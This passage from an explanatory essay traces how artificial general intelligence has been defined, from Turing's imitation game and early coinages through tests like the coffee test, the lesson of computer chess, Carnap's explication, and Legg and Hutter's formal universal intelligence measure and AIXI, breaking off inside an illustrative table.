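# Defining artificial general intelligence as human-level competence, and why the definition is left informal

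## Where the term comes from and what a definition of it has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that reasons and acts at about human level or better across a wide range of tasks. The usual contrast is with narrow AI, which does one kind of job. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a clear example of narrow AI because it could only play chess. A machine would clearly count as AGI if it could keep a firm's accounts, teach a chemistry class and learn an unfamiliar trade, all about as well as a competent adult.

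Almost all the disagreement is about systems that fall between these cases, and a good deal of money and policy now depends on whether they count as AGI. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent. Two weeks later, the science journalist George Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI had existed for several years, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

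### How the term arose

The idea of replacing a hard-to-define word with something that can be checked is older than the term AGI. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define "machine" or "think". He remarked that settling their meaning by common usage would turn the question into an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

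Typing hides the players' voices and bodies, so the game separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, while the interrogator can still ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. The imagined player takes half a minute over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred, as a person might. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

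Turing saw that a machine might fail his test even if it did something that should be called thinking, because what it did could be very different from what a person does. He called this main objection very strong, but replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did pass. Half a century later, Pennachin and Goertzel concluded in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that passing the test is sufficient for AGI but not necessary. They noted that people would likewise fail a test that required them to pass for a pocket calculator. Some theorists doubt that passing Turing's test is even sufficient.

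The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, though it did not spread from there. Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, was writing about arms races and warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could destabilize the balance between military powers. He used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace a human mind in practically any phase of industrial or military operations, such as managing a mine or planning a battle.

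The term spread from a book title. In the early 2000s Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were collecting chapters from researchers who still hoped to build machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel told the story in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) to Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. The book's working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends to ask for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper.

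Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, gives two reasons for passing over the rival term "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd and rather insulting label for something like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a different claim, which Goertzel traces to John Searle, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel and Pennachin (2006) used Legg's phrase as the title of their book, *Artificial General Intelligence*. A workshop took place in Bethesda, Maryland, the same year, and an annual conference began in 2008.

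AI researchers from that time disagree about the term's purpose. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after a run of single-task successes such as Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research in those years, heard it as a pejorative that divided her colleagues into serious people and time-wasters, even though much of the "narrow" work later helped the whole field. Pennachin and Goertzel give her reading some support in their book, where they write that AGI, rather than narrow AI, is "properly the primary focus" of AI research.

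Goertzel thought that earlier discussions of human-level AI had tied the goal to some favorite method of reaching it, and he wanted a community that was neutral about methods. So he and Pennachin held that intelligence is about "what, not how", though they allowed that certain inner structures might turn out to be unavoidable. Twenty years later, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the same position in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), where they look at what a system can accomplish and stay agnostic about its mechanism.

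The early definitions differed on other points. The preface to the 2006 book, which Burnell and colleagues quote, describes AGI without mentioning humans, as AI systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones that they did not know about when they were created. Gubrud's definition does not mention self-understanding, and measures machines against the human brain and the work that people do.

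### Generality, performance level and acting

"About human level across a wide range of tasks" combines two measurements. Generality is how wide a range of tasks or environments a system can handle. Performance level is how well it does on a given task, usually compared with some group of people. A system can be high on one and low on the other. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate.

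The best-known attempt to separate performance from generality is *Levels of AGI*, a framework that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes its definitions. Performance is how capable a system is at a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. The framework therefore grades a system's performance and separately labels the system narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarize the scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). In their summary, the Go program AlphaGo is "Virtuoso Narrow AI", a grade that stands for the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and the general systems of around 2024 reach only the "Emerging" grade.

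A simple split between narrow and general seems too coarse. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five degrees of generality instead. That seems right, if only because people are not fully general either. Pennachin and Goertzel mention that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general. Whoever defines the term therefore has to choose how general is general enough.

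Much apparent disagreement about facts comes from giving different weight to how many kinds of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that AGI came with language models, because people can ask them to do an open-ended set of things. Someone who also requires a system to do most of those things as well as a competent adult can accept everything he says about the early models and still deny that they were AGI.

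The word "acts" in the informal description also leaves open whether AGI needs a body. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and Mitchell recounts how common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks, narrowing first to cognitive tasks and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. *Defining AI Agents* reports a compromise in which physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required for it.

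The other choice is whether an AGI must have goals of its own. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses "oracles", systems that answer questions, possibly at a superintelligent level, but pursue no goals of their own. An oracle could win Turing's game, which only requires replies, but it would not meet the 2006 preface's requirement of autonomous self-control. *Levels of AGI* avoids the dilemma by grading autonomy separately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes that autonomy scale as a measure of how people and the system work together, with no effect on the grade for performance and generality. The separation is neat, but it allows two systems to hold the same AGI grade when one only answers questions and the other runs a business.

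### What AGI does not mean

AGI is a matter of what a system can do, so a definition of it can leave open whether the system is conscious, meaning whether it experiences anything. Gubrud said explicitly that his systems would not have to be conscious or have any other trait irrelevant to their work. Pennachin and Goertzel, founders of the field, were less careful. Their introduction describes an AGI program as controlling itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings", which reads like a mind with an inner life, though a few pages later they insist on judging by behavior. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who use the term today are really asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious, or else they mean superintelligence.

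Superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The early AGI researchers expected machines to get there, since nothing suggests that people are the peak of what is possible; "the human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel tells Musser. Superintelligence is distinct from AGI, but the two are hard to separate for a reason Gubrud gave in 1997. A machine that reasoned as well as a person would also work without breaks, have direct access to databases and fast arithmetic, and could be copied instead of needing twenty years of education. He thought reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability. The first AGI could therefore well beat people at many things, but it would not be a superintelligence if it only matched them at the rest.

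### Why a long list of skills may not be enough

A system does not become general just by doing a long enough list of things well. Muehlhauser tests this with a hypothetical system in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013). If a team combined the best narrow programs available into one "Kludge AI", it would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few.

Nearly everyone is also bad or middling at most tasks and far above average at a handful. Muehlhauser adds that psychologists find people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that the Kludge AI would probably show a similar pattern, because extra hardware would improve many of its programs at once. Scores alone therefore do not reveal what the Kludge AI lacks. In his account, it lacks the capacity to solve more or less arbitrary problems in more or less arbitrary environments, and to apply what it learned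 in one domain to another. He sums up general intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Adding a thousand more programs would let the system do more tasks, but it would still have nothing to apply to a task that nobody foresaw.

In a test for AGI, high marks on tasks the builders prepared for are weak evidence of generality. This is partly why Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to use private tasks that the system has not seen.

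The example leaves open whether some collection of parts could be general. Pennachin and Goertzel thought a combination could work if the parts shared one way of representing knowledge, but that merely joining modules from different schools of AI would not. Today's language models make the question harder. Their basic training is a single task, predicting the next word. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world, so a system that masters this seemingly narrow task gains a much broader capacity. These models can also use other software for things they do poorly. A system in which a language model chooses among such tools is not obviously a kludge, and the way to find out is to give it a problem for which nobody built a tool.

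### Informal, operational and formal definitions

An informal definition is a description that people can apply to clear cases but that gives no procedure for borderline ones. The sentence from the 2006 preface is a good example, since it mentions "a variety of complex problems" without specifying how many or how complex. People manage with such descriptions all the time. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that nobody has trouble calling a friend intelligent for getting an A in calculus, or a cat for learning to hide at the word "vet". It is harder to say exactly what the friend and the cat have in common.

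An operational definition names a test or measurement and a passing mark. Turing's game is an early example. Another is the "coffee test", which Muehlhauser takes from a 2012 paper by Goertzel and colleagues. In this test, a robot enters an average American house and works out how to make coffee, which includes finding the machine, the coffee and the right buttons. Anyone can see whether it succeeds, but a machine may pass a test in a way its examiners never imagined, and the pass then means less than they expected. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort, but chess machines later succeeded without AGI following. Muehlhauser adds that if he had been an AI scientist in the 1960s, he might have made the same mistake about driverless cars, because he would not have guessed that Google would first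 map almost every road in the country in fine detail.

A formal definition is written in mathematics, so people can prove results from it. Legg and Hutter began with an informal sentence, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula covering every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. People can use the formula to prove which agent would score highest, but *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that they can't use it to score a real system directly.

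Researchers disagree about how to define AGI. Muehlhauser would leave the definition loose for now, because people did useful work on numbers and on self-driving cars before they had exact definitions of either. Legg and Hutter want a mathematical definition. Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, would compare machines with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties. Others would judge machines by which jobs they can do. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues, as other critics do, that the field should stop organizing itself around the idea at all. The disagreement is largely about whether "human level" names a single standard, whether a vague definition is still useful once real systems approach that level, and what alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, needs from the definition.

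## The case for leaving the definition informal

Luke Muehlhauser made the case for an informal definition in two 2013 posts for MIRI. He was answering experts who would not discuss human-level AI because nobody had defined it. Pat Hayes, a former president of AAAI, a society of AI researchers, declined to predict when human-level AI would arrive because he did not accept the notion as meaningful. Asked the same question, William Uther said the term was not well defined, and Alan Bundy said the concept was not well formed. In the earlier post, *What is Intelligence?*, Muehlhauser grants that exact definitions are important but denies that people need one before discussing AGI seriously.

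### Why precision can come late

The main argument for leaving the definition informal is that exact definitions usually come late in an inquiry. It comes from Bertrand Russell, who held that people cannot start with anything precise and have to reach precision as they go along. The physicist Milan Ćirković gives the example of number. People calculated for thousands of years, but mathematicians defined "number" in the modern sense only after developing axiomatic set theory in the twentieth century. Mathematicians also used the square root of −1 before they knew what it could mean, because it shortened their work and led to correct results. They took two hundred years to find out why. The philosopher Daniel Dennett refuses to define his terms at the outset, and compares himself to a sculptor who roughs out a block of marble before approaching the final surfaces.

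The mathematical examples are weaker than they look. Mathematicians who could not say what a number is still had exact rules for adding and multiplying, so they could check each other's sums. They also had a rule that the square root of −1 gives −1 when multiplied by itself. AGI researchers have no comparable rules, so two of them can disagree about whether a system is generally intelligent without either being able to show the other a mistake. Still, the history of mathematics shows that people can do good work on something they have not defined, and Muehlhauser needs little more than that to answer someone who refuses to discuss the subject.

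The self-driving car is a closer comparison, since people named it long before they could build it. They have defined the term vaguely and in various ways since the 1930s, and Muehlhauser lists machines that might or might not have qualified. A modified 1955 Studebaker could detect obstacles with sound waves and brake, but it could steer only through turns programmed in advance. In the 1980s the VaMoRs vehicle steered by computer vision but was not ready for public roads. The Navlab car crossed the United States in 1995 and drove itself for 98.2 percent of the trip. Ten years later several robotic cars finished a 132-mile off-road course given only the GPS coordinates of the route, and in 2007 others finished an urban race while obeying traffic laws. By 2013 Google's car had driven more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, though it still had trouble with snow and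 difficult merges. At every stage people could have argued about whether the latest machine was really a self-driving car, but engineers made progress without settling the question.

One objection is that the engineers had measures of progress, which are more useful than a definition. They could count accidents, measure speed, and record how long a car drove unassisted and how often it got stuck. Muehlhauser raises this objection in a footnote and replies that AI researchers also have many precise measures, although it is hard to know how much each one contributes to the final goal of AGI.

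That concession matters more than he acknowledges. A car that crashes less often is a better self-driving car by any definition, because people want to travel safely. A higher score on an AI test is progress toward AGI only if the test has something to do with generality, and researchers need some idea of what generality is to judge that. The comparison with cars therefore suggests that researchers can work without agreeing on exactly when AGI will have been reached, but they still need a rough idea of what they are aiming for. Muehlhauser seems to accept this, because he adds that the term is useless if it carries no information and then offers a rough definition.

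The history of the car also suggests that the experts had a point. Hayes, Uther and Bundy were answering a question about when human-level AI would arrive, and an answer can be no more exact than that term. Suppose someone in 1980 had predicted self-driving cars by 1995. Navlab would have proved them right for anyone who accepted a car that drove itself for 98.2 percent of a trip, but someone with a stricter definition would have said in 2013 that self-driving cars had still not arrived. This is a good reason to give a wide range of dates or to state which machine the forecast is about, but not much of a reason to refuse to discuss the question.

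### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Muehlhauser's rough definition starts from Legg and Hutter's informal sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments. He calls this ability optimization power because the agent uses it to push the world toward outcomes it prefers. Like Goertzel and Pennachin, he leaves out how the agent achieves its goals, since people mostly want to know whether an AI could replace human workers or improve its own abilities without help. The idea also allows comparisons between very different things, and he cites James Albus, who wanted a definition that would cover the range from an insect to Einstein and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated possible computer.

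Muehlhauser then adds a condition about resources. Suppose two programs plan equally good delivery routes for any city, but one runs on a phone and the other needs a data center. They have the same optimization power, yet the program on the phone seems more intelligent. So he suggests that intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources used, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, had called "efficient cross-domain optimization". The word "cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

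An informal definition of this kind has real content, which many others lack. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky reviews 71 definitions that Shane Legg compiled. He dismisses the 18 from dictionaries and the 35 from psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts". He objects that they explain intelligence with other words for what human minds do, which doesn't help someone looking at a machine. He thinks some of the 18 definitions from AI researchers do better because they mention goals, limited resources or the size of the space a system has to search.

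The working definition still does not settle which domains count or how much. Muehlhauser says that a more exact version would need a standard set of preferences and environments, which he would weight toward human concerns. People care more about whether an AI can do science than whether it can paint abstract art, and more about its success inside the solar system than inside a black hole. This weighting is sensible, but it makes the measure depend partly on what people happen to care about.

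It is just as unclear which resources count. They might include time, energy, computing hardware, or training examples, and a system can use little of one and a lot of another. Taken literally, dividing by resources might also give a thermostat a higher ratio than a person, because it uses almost nothing, even though it achieves very little. The term "cross-domain" presumably rules this out, but Muehlhauser gives no rule for weighing breadth against resource use.

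A larger gap is that the definition describes a scale but sets no threshold for AGI. Two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given system is intelligent enough, over enough domains, to qualify.

### Tests as provisional markers

In his later post, *What is AGI?*, Muehlhauser considers four tests that could supply the missing threshold, ordered from what he thought was easiest to hardest. The first is a version of the Turing test based on the Loebner Prize, a competition for conversational programs. To win the top prize of $100,000, a program would have had to convince half the judges that it was human during a free conversation of about 30 minutes, and also interpret sound and pictures.

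The coffee test came next. It goes back to Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build a robot that could pass it. Goertzel's "robot college student test" ranked above it. A robot passes that test by enrolling at a university, taking classes as human students do, and getting its degree. Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether machines could do economically important jobs, was at the top.

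The order has not held up well. Language models can now hold long conversations and do much of the written work of a degree, but making coffee in a stranger's kitchen remains hard. *Can Claude teach me to make coffee* (December 2025) removed the problem of building a robot by having a person act as the body for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. It still counts three mistakes from which the model could not recover without human help. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in newer Claude models tested on everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. In 100 simulations that the researchers had designed to bring out failures, one model brought a toddler a knife 30 times.

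Real robots are getting closer. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes a humanoid from the company Figure that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had never seen. In one comparison it completed 56 percent of whole tasks, while a similar model without the same preliminary training on human behavior completed 9 percent. The Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that researchers at Stanford and Caltech used GPT-6 Astra to control a humanoid that collected coffee packets and threw out spoiled milk in an unfamiliar kitchen. The researchers have shown two tasks in a single laboratory kitchen, and the robot did not brew anything.

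The coffee test leaves much to judgment, as one coffee-making robot shows. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a robotic arm that the university's engineers built to prepare coffee in a busy kitchen. According to The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges*, the arm follows spoken instructions and finds a mug by working out how to open unfamiliar drawers. It cannot walk into a house, so strictly speaking it has not passed. If someone mounted it on wheels, examiners would still have to decide how many houses it must manage, how often it may fail, and whether its builders may train it on coffee and little else, because the test does not specify these things. The question about training matters most, since a robot that could only make coffee would be a clear example of narrow AI. To decide what a pass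 shows, the examiners would have to return to the informal idea that the test was supposed to replace.

Muehlhauser leaned toward the employment test but adopted it only provisionally. He expected to choose a new definition within 20 years, as AGI drew nearer. He was thinking of history, especially the history of chess.

### The lesson of chess

In 1958, Newell and colleagues put chess at the core of human intellectual effort. The statistician I. J. Good took a similar view in 1976, writing that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of machine ultraintelligence, his term for superintelligence. A computer beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988 and the world champion in 1997, but in 2013 AGI still seemed to Muehlhauser several decades away.

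A mistaken forecast would have done little harm by itself, but the historian Nathan Ensmenger argues in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that the choice of chess also changed what AI researchers worked on. The title refers to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it is cheap and convenient. Chess was convenient too. The mathematician Claude Shannon explained in 1950 that it had exact rules and a clear goal, and was neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Chess players also had a notation, a library of recorded games and a rating system, so programmers could measure improvement from year to year. Few other areas of AI could show their sponsors such measurable progress.

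Shannon described two ways for a computer to play chess. It could use knowledge of the game to pick out a few promising lines, as a strong player does, or it could search through the possible moves by brute force. He preferred the selective approach but described only the brute-force one in detail. In that method, the program builds a tree of possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. It scores each position at the end of the tree, for instance by counting nine points for a queen and one for a pawn, then works backward, assuming that each side always picks its best move. This procedure, called minimax, needs very little knowledge of chess and plays better on a faster computer.

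By the early 1970s minimax programs were winning the computer chess tournaments, and programmers almost completely abandoned selective search. Deep Blue eventually examined 200 million positions a second, whereas studies of human players found that they rarely look more than a move or two ahead. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained in 1997 that it was as if geneticists had spent the century breeding fruit flies for racing and ended up with a little science and some very fast flies. Ensmenger concludes that the work on computer chess produced few fundamental insights.

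This supports Muehlhauser's caution, though perhaps not his conclusion. Researchers did pursue whatever would satisfy an exact criterion. But they had chosen chess because almost everyone believed, informally, that playing it well takes thought, not because anyone had defined intelligence as skill at chess. Their informal idea of intelligence did not prevent a bad choice of test, and if anything led to it. The mistake was using a single task to measure a general ability. We can learn little from chess about how a test made of many unfamiliar tasks would have fared.

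If researchers had defined machine intelligence as skill at chess, they would have had to call Deep Blue intelligent in 1997. Because their idea of intelligence was informal, they could look at how Deep Blue worked and see that it was not what they had been after.

Critics call this moving the bar, and they have a case. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher and AI researcher Pei Wang explains that if people define AI as making computers solve problems that only a human mind can solve, each success removes a problem from the list, and AI becomes "whatever hasn't been done yet". Shannon had already written in 1950 that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their concept of thinking.

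People might also learn something about chess, a possibility Shannon did not mention. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reacted to Deep Blue by saying that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He had changed his belief about chess while keeping his idea of thinking. In the same 1958 paper, Newell and colleagues had already warned that there might be a trick to chess, a device as unlike human methods as the wheel is unlike the leg, which would play excellent chess but explain nothing about human thought.

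So a revision is fair if it rests on a reason someone gave, or could have given, before the machine succeeded. An informal definition makes unfair revisions easy because there is no text to hold anyone to. Even without an exact definition, people can reduce this problem by writing down beforehand what would make a success count for less, as Newell's group did. An exact test doesn't fully solve the problem either. Checkmate is about as clear as a criterion can be, and people still decided it had been the wrong one.

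### A name for something observed

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend informality on different grounds in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They treat "intelligence" as a label for a natural phenomenon that people have observed but don't yet understand well. They point out that over the past thirty years humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. They argue that something about human brains explains this, along with particle accelerators, novels and military campaigns, and that it needs a name whether or not anyone can define it.

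Proponents of an informal definition compare intelligence to fire. People made fire long before they understood combustion, and engineers can likewise build intelligent machines without understanding intelligence. A forest fire also burns people whether or not they know any chemistry. Similarly, an AI that did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would have the same effects on the world even if a skeptic were right, on some definitions, that it was not truly intelligent.

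An undefined term can still carry information, because a word can get its meaning from examples, as "fire" did. For "general intelligence", the difference between people and chimpanzees is a clear example. The vagueness of the term is therefore not a good reason to feel reassured.

The comparison with fire supports an informal definition less strongly than its proponents suggest. Fires are similar enough that people rarely argue about whether something is burning. But the human advantage over chimpanzees might come from one ability or from several that happen to occur together in people, such as language, planning and learning from others. If there are several, engineers could build a machine with only some of them, and the single label "general intelligence" would then be misleading. Even with fire, recognizing it is not always enough, because people in a town near a forest have to decide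 how close the flames may come before everyone leaves.

Muehlhauser runs into the same difficulty when he mentions Justice Potter Stewart, who declined to define pornography but wrote "I know it when I see it". That was adequate for Stewart but little help to anyone who wanted to know beforehand what the court would allow.

### When a concept needs to be exact

How exact a term has to be therefore depends on what people want to do with it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made this part of his account of explication, which means replacing a rough concept with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a concept needs explication only if it is not clear enough for the purpose at hand, and can otherwise be left as it is. An inexact concept can still be made clear. De Benedetto (2023) quotes Carnap's instruction to first make the rough concept as clear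 as possible "by informal explanations and examples".

Carnap gave four criteria for a good replacement. It should be similar enough to the old concept to be used in its place, exact, simple, and fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state laws or prove theorems. Each is a matter of degree, and a replacement can be less similar to the old concept if it does better on the other criteria. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish, although the everyday word had covered them, because the narrower concept was more useful. A concept can also become exact in stages. People first had the word "warm", then the comparison "warmer than", and later temperature in degrees. This suggests that AI researchers may be able to agree that one system is more general than another well before they agree on how general an AGI must be.

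Astronomers followed Carnap's timing with the word "planet". For a long time they needed no binding definition, because everyone agreed on the nine known planets. Then they found more similar objects orbiting the Sun and did not know what to call them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, the International Astronomical Union settled the matter in 2006 by requiring that a planet orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. Pluto was the only one of the nine that did not meet these criteria.

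The word "planet" is a better model for AGI than number or the self-driving car, because its informal meaning eventually stopped being enough. It also shows a drawback of waiting to define a term: people had long been taught that Pluto was a planet, and the 2006 definition contradicted what they had learned. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many of the original problems came from muddled language. Both points apply to AGI. Someone who wonders whether a machine can do whatever people do will not feel that a passing mark on some test answers the question, but the question may be too vague to have an answer.

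Wang applies Carnap's criteria to intelligence. Similarity requires that the concept fit an ordinary person and leave out a program that merely sorts lists, without depending on traits that only humans could have. He compares this to the difference between wanting to fly and wanting to fly like a bird. Exactness rules out defining intelligence by other vague words such as "mind" or "thinking". For Wang, a fruitful definition shows the people building a system which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to ignore.

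By these standards, efficient cross-domain optimization does well on similarity and simplicity but badly on exactness. It is moderately fruitful. A researcher in 1970 could have used it to see that a better chess program was not a step toward general intelligence, which would have been quite useful, but it gives little guidance about what to build instead.

Wang agrees with Muehlhauser that researchers cannot wait for an accepted definition, and that many sciences went without one for a long time. He disagrees about how much harm vagueness does. Researchers who mean different things by AI cannot agree on tests or milestones, and policymakers cannot tell what they are regulating. He thinks even the possibility of superintelligence depends on the definition. If intelligence is the set of problems that a system can solve, machines can go on exceeding people indefinitely. If it is a set of principles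 for making good decisions, a machine that follows them may solve more problems than people do, but there is no higher kind of intelligence. People who use the word informally could argue about superintelligence without noticing that they define intelligence differently.

Wang also doubts that anyone works without a definition. A researcher who thinks the whole debate is a waste of time still chooses goals, methods and tests, and these choices amount to a working definition that nobody has examined. Muehlhauser's practice fares well against this objection, because he wrote his rough definition down and listed its problems. If a definition is both informal and unstated, one part of a team may design a system to imitate human behavior while another designs it to solve problems by whatever means work best. Wang thinks no technical fix will rescue the project if those aims turn out to be incompatible.

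## The case for a mathematical definition

An informal definition can also be the starting point for a formal one. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) looked for recurring features in the seventy-odd definitions that Yudkowsky mostly dismissed. They found that people usually describe intelligence as a property of an individual interacting with its surroundings, connect it with success at some goal, and expect it to hold up when goals and surroundings change. From these features they built their definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

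Legg and Hutter reject some definitions. The psychologist Lewis Terman equated intelligence with abstract thinking, which they consider barely a definition because abstract thinking then has to be defined. V. A. C. Henmon included the knowledge a person possesses, and they wonder whether a library would then be intelligent. A statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, learning quickly and other abilities. Legg and Hutter do not dispute the list, but they treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities. An agent that could not plan would fail in many environments, so their definition covers planning without requiring it, and a machine that succeeded in some other way would still count as intelligent.

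Legg and Hutter also leave out efficiency, which Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky treat as central. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Muehlhauser's example of the delivery programs suggests the opposite, since the one on the phone does seem cleverer, though people may be admiring its design more than its ability. Leaving efficiency out at least means Legg and Hutter don't have to decide how to weigh time against energy or hardware.

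### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter treat every task as a series of rounds. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In their Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. A smarter agent keeps count of the results in case the coins are biased.

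In the definition, the agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect in μ. The definition includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The usual alternative is to discount later rewards, but that requires choosing a discount rate. An agent that values each round at 95 percent of the one before plans only about 20 rounds ahead, and for any fixed horizon, some task requires a longer one.

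The set E contains every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Because E is infinite, its members can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent that prefers simple explanations should do well on average, so simple environments get more weight.

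To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long random string has a high K, since there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to write it out. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes environment μ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment has weight 2^(−K(μ)). The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is then

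Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in E. In words, Υ is the agent's expected reward in every environment, added up with simple environments counting for more.

The formula ranks some familiar cases sensibly. Deep Blue would get a very low total because it would earn a high reward in the environment "chess" and very little anywhere else. A crude learner that records its observations, actions and resulting rewards in a table would score higher, because nearly every environment has some pattern that such a table can capture. If the table also covers the previous round, the learner can succeed in an environment that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down", which raises its total further.

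### AIXI, and why nobody can compute it

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter described in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, each weighted by 2^(−K). After each round, it rules out or lowers the weight of hypotheses that fit its observations poorly. It then considers every possible future under the remaining hypotheses and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter's measure came out of this work, which is why AIXI scores highest.

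No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ, because no program can calculate K in general. To be certain that a program is the shortest one, someone would have to know what every shorter program produces. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. People can only find an upper limit for K and lower it when they find a shorter program. Even if they had K, working through all possible futures would be infeasible.

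Legg and Hutter accept that their definition of intelligence cannot be checked completely, but they have a good reason for keeping a definition separate from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity that could be used to compress it, and they cannot check that completely either. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of statistical tests, someone could design a sequence with an obvious pattern that passes them all. Similarly, chess was once treated as a test of intelligence, and people built programs that played it well but could do little else. Legg and Hutter think researchers should keep improving the tests without changing the definition.

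### The choice of reference machine

K depends on which machine runs the programs. Legg and Hutter call this the reference machine, and choosing one is rather like choosing a programming language, since a task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. Much can depend on this choice. For example, suppose there are only two environments, X and Y, and agent A is very good at X while agent B is perfect at Y.

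| Agent | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Υ if K is 2 for X and 5 for Y | Υ if K is 5 for X and 2 for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
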